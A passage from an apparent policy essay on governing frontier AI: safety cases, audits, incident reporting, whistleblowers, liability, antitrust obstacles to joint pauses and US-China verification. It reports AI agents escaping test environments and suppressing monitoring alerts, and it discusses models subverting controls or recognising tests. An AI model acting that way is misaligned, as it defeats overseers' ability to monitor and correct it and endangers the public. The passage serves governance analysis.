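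There is some evidence that outside review changes what companies write. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the second. The public also learned from METR's later stay at the company how much AI was speeding up development there. But there is no public evidence that an embedded evaluator has delayed a training run or stopped a release. An evaluator has no power to do either, and the company can end the arrangement.

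### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular training run or release is safe. It is divided into claims, with evidence for each, so that an evaluator has something definite to check. Requiring a safety case makes the company show that the system is safe, so a regulator doesn't have to prove it dangerous.

Apollo's work at OpenAI shows how this might look for AI. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it:

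1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claims depend on each other. The fact that nobody has seen a model attempt subversion is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed. A clean test result means less if the model recognised the test. When an evaluator refutes one claim, the company knows which part of its argument has failed and can work on it before it continues.

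OpenAI says the embedded assessments complement its own safety cases, which no US federal law requires it to write. The European Union comes closer to requiring them with a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to send the authorities a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable before they put it on the market.

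A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI company that has spent billions on a training run will be tempted to make the same assumption. Safety cases are therefore most useful when somebody outside the company can reject them and the company has to write them before training begins.

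### Audits and fines

Illinois's SB 315 makes outside audits mandatory. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 cover the auditors, including who may do the work. That matters because an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. California enacted its first law on AI auditors only in September, so there is no evidence yet of whether it changes how companies behave.

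The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on models, and require companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

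The fine looks small next to the penalty that works in the game, which is about a third of the prize for leading alone. With revenue of about $65 billion a year, Anthropic would pay at most about $2 billion, or roughly 0.13% of the $1.5 trillion at which investors valued the company. The comparison is rough, because the Commission could impose more than one fine and a valuation includes much more than the reward for racing. But a company that believed a few months' lead would decide everything would probably race and pay the fine.

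The power to take a model off the European market is a greater threat but harder to use, because European companies and hospitals may already depend on the model. The Act also mainly governs models that companies offer in Europe, so it has less control over models they keep for their own research. Those models could do the most to speed up AI development.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

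Companies have often taken weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers found out, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency when unsure how much an incident mattered.

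California no longer relies on promises alone. Its frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Such a deadline is useful only if the law covers the right incidents. As enacted, SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified on that ground. (A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without hurting anyone, but only in some circumstances.)

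Companies also have a reason to investigate and disclose as little as possible, because what they publish can be used against them in court. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he cited the company's own report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty for it. AI companies could get similar leniency for prompt reports, with a heavier penalty for hiding an incident than for the incident itself.

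Employees can report what a company leaves out. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to an embedded evaluator, which has turned out to be an important gap.

This autumn, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn less from frightened staff whatever the reason for the firings. Legislators could extend whistleblower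 protections to employees who talk to approved evaluators.

Whistleblower protection makes secret racing riskier, because a hidden training run needs many people and any of them might report it. It does little for a company's rivals, who can't count on somebody coming forward.

### Liability and insurance

Bonta's lawsuit is the first by a state over the cyberattacks. It relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law and alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. California sued even though AI investment has helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

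Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Giving up profits would be a particularly suitable remedy, because a company that expected to hand over whatever it gained by racing and cutting corners would have no commercial reason to do so. But a court would first have to work out which profits came from the risky practices. The case is only weeks old, so it provides no evidence yet that liability makes a frontier developer more careful.

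Liability works best for harms that a company can pay for. If a disaster costs more than the company is worth, the company goes bankrupt without paying for the rest of the damage. Liability therefore gives it no extra reason to avoid the worst outcomes, including human extinction, after which nobody could sue. Courts could still use smaller incidents to make companies fix weaknesses that might lead to larger ones.

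Compulsory insurance would charge AI companies for risk before anything went wrong. Insurers would charge careless companies higher premiums and would want to inspect their safeguards. The United States has required operators of nuclear plants to carry insurance since the 1950s, and limits their liability for accidents. No federal law requires frontier AI developers to have it. Insurers would struggle to set premiums because they normally rely on past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They might refuse to cover the most serious risks.

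Criminal law may give companies a small incentive to have outsiders test their AI. On 3 December, the US Department of Justice announced guidance for prosecutors on judging how well companies control their AI. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasises limits on what automated systems may do, continuous monitoring and independent testing. It creates no new crime, but prosecutors already consider such controls when they decide whether to bring charges, so evidence of independent testing could help a company under investigation.

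### Agreements between companies

If each company would slow down provided its rivals did too, an agreement could work with few penalties. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed one based on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They investigate and reduce the danger, then resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

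Competition law makes it difficult for AI companies to agree to a joint pause. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But courts ordinarily treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would endanger the public.

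The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. If each company decides for itself, the risk is small, but each has little assurance that the others will follow. A formal promise to stop carries much more risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The commitments and checks that make an agreement credible to rivals would also help a court establish that an illegal agreement existed.

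Officials show little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that companies want protection from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and offered the companies a meeting. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

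Companies can therefore probably warn each other about a dangerous behaviour today. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But slowing down together remains legally risky.

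When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption, most opposed it but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Such a letter might be enough for a narrow agreement on testing. But it doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages.

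On 21 September, nine days after Amodei called for a slower pace, the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers. The companies had announced no binding agreement by then. If talking publicly about a slowdown is enough to bring a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will worry much more about signing an agreement to slow down.

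A law requiring every developer to stop at the same threshold would largely solve this problem, because companies following the law are not conspiring. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. It would also solve the problem in the game, since no company would need to trust a rival's promise. By early December there was no public evidence of a joint slowdown, and Anthropic had made its own decision on the delay it announced on 30 November.

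### Agreements between states

A law in one country leaves companies elsewhere free to race. The main agreement between the United States and China so far, which Trump and Xi reached in September, provides for talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump adopted the term "Super Intelligence" after complaining about the word "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and an executive order of 29 September directs US agencies to use it as their ordinary name for the technology. The name of the talks therefore doesn't show that Washington expects machines far more capable than people.

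Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the trip, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries should use the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up direct warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. At a summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

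None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, but the incident channel can still give each government useful information. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. An early warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. There is no public evidence yet that the channel has done this, or that the talks have changed any company's plans.

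For a shared slowdown, according to Felstead, Anthropic wants several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others have stopped. The developers would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. These choices are political as well as technical. For example, a trigger that stops the leading developer first will appeal mainly to its competitors.

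Inspectors would then have to find the computers used to train frontier models. Training takes very large numbers of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Governments could declare their large data centres, and inspectors could compare the declarations with chip sales, power use and satellite images. These checks would make a very large site hard to hide, though chips might still be smuggled or spread across many smaller sites.

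Inspectors would find it harder to establish what the declared chips are doing. A company that has paused training can still serve its customers, and inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart. This is often difficult because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. Inspectors could examine logs, or chips could carry devices that record their work, but neither side would want to reveal its trade secrets or military programmes to the other. Better training methods also produce the same capabilities with fewer chips, so any limit on computing would have to fall over time.

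Verification can deter cheating without detecting it immediately. Suppose the two-company game at C = 20 describes two countries over ten rounds. A country that cheats while the other paces gains an extra 3.4 per round until the other notices. After that both race, and the cheating country loses 3.6 per round compared with continued pacing. If the cheating stays hidden for five rounds, the country gains 17 and then loses 18, so it would have done better by complying. If it stays hidden for six, the country does better by cheating. Inspectors in this example therefore have to catch a violation by about halfway through the period that matters. If AI research is speeding up, that could mean within weeks, so an inspection system that takes a year to negotiate has to exist before anyone wants to use it.

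### Protection for incumbents, weak standards and work that moves abroad

When Amodei called in June for mandatory tests of the most dangerous capabilities, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Ferguson and Gomez of Cohere made similar accusations in September. They have a point, because an audit that costs a few million dollars is trivial for Anthropic but a burden for a smaller developer. However, the FRONTIER Act would require audits only of larger companies. Ferguson's suspicion also applies mainly to companies that seek both new rules and an antitrust exemption, and a government can adopt the rules without granting the exemption.

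Bad standards may be a greater danger than strict ones. OpenAI says it hopes its pilot will help establish good practice for the whole industry. If a later law copied the pilot's terms, evaluators everywhere could be limited to a list of approved employees, with no access to internal messages. Apollo warns in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Legislators could write the purpose into the law, for instance that an evaluator must be able to test every claim in a safety case, and let an agency update the methods. The agency could weaken the methods as quickly as it could strengthen them, so the results would depend on the people who run it.

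The fear that rules will push AI work abroad has less support so far. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the model was trained, so a company can't avoid them by moving its laboratory. In California, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times found that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital this year, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors evidently stayed, but SB 53 requires little more than published plans and incident reports, so it gave them little reason to leave.

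A mandatory pause would give companies and investors a much stronger reason to move abroad than lighter rules would. A company couldn't easily move a gigawatt of data centres and its best researchers to another country within a few months, but investors could put their next hundred billion dollars somewhere else. Because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, governments could slow this by restricting chip sales to countries that refused to join the pause. China would remain the main exception, because it has its own developers and is building its own chips.
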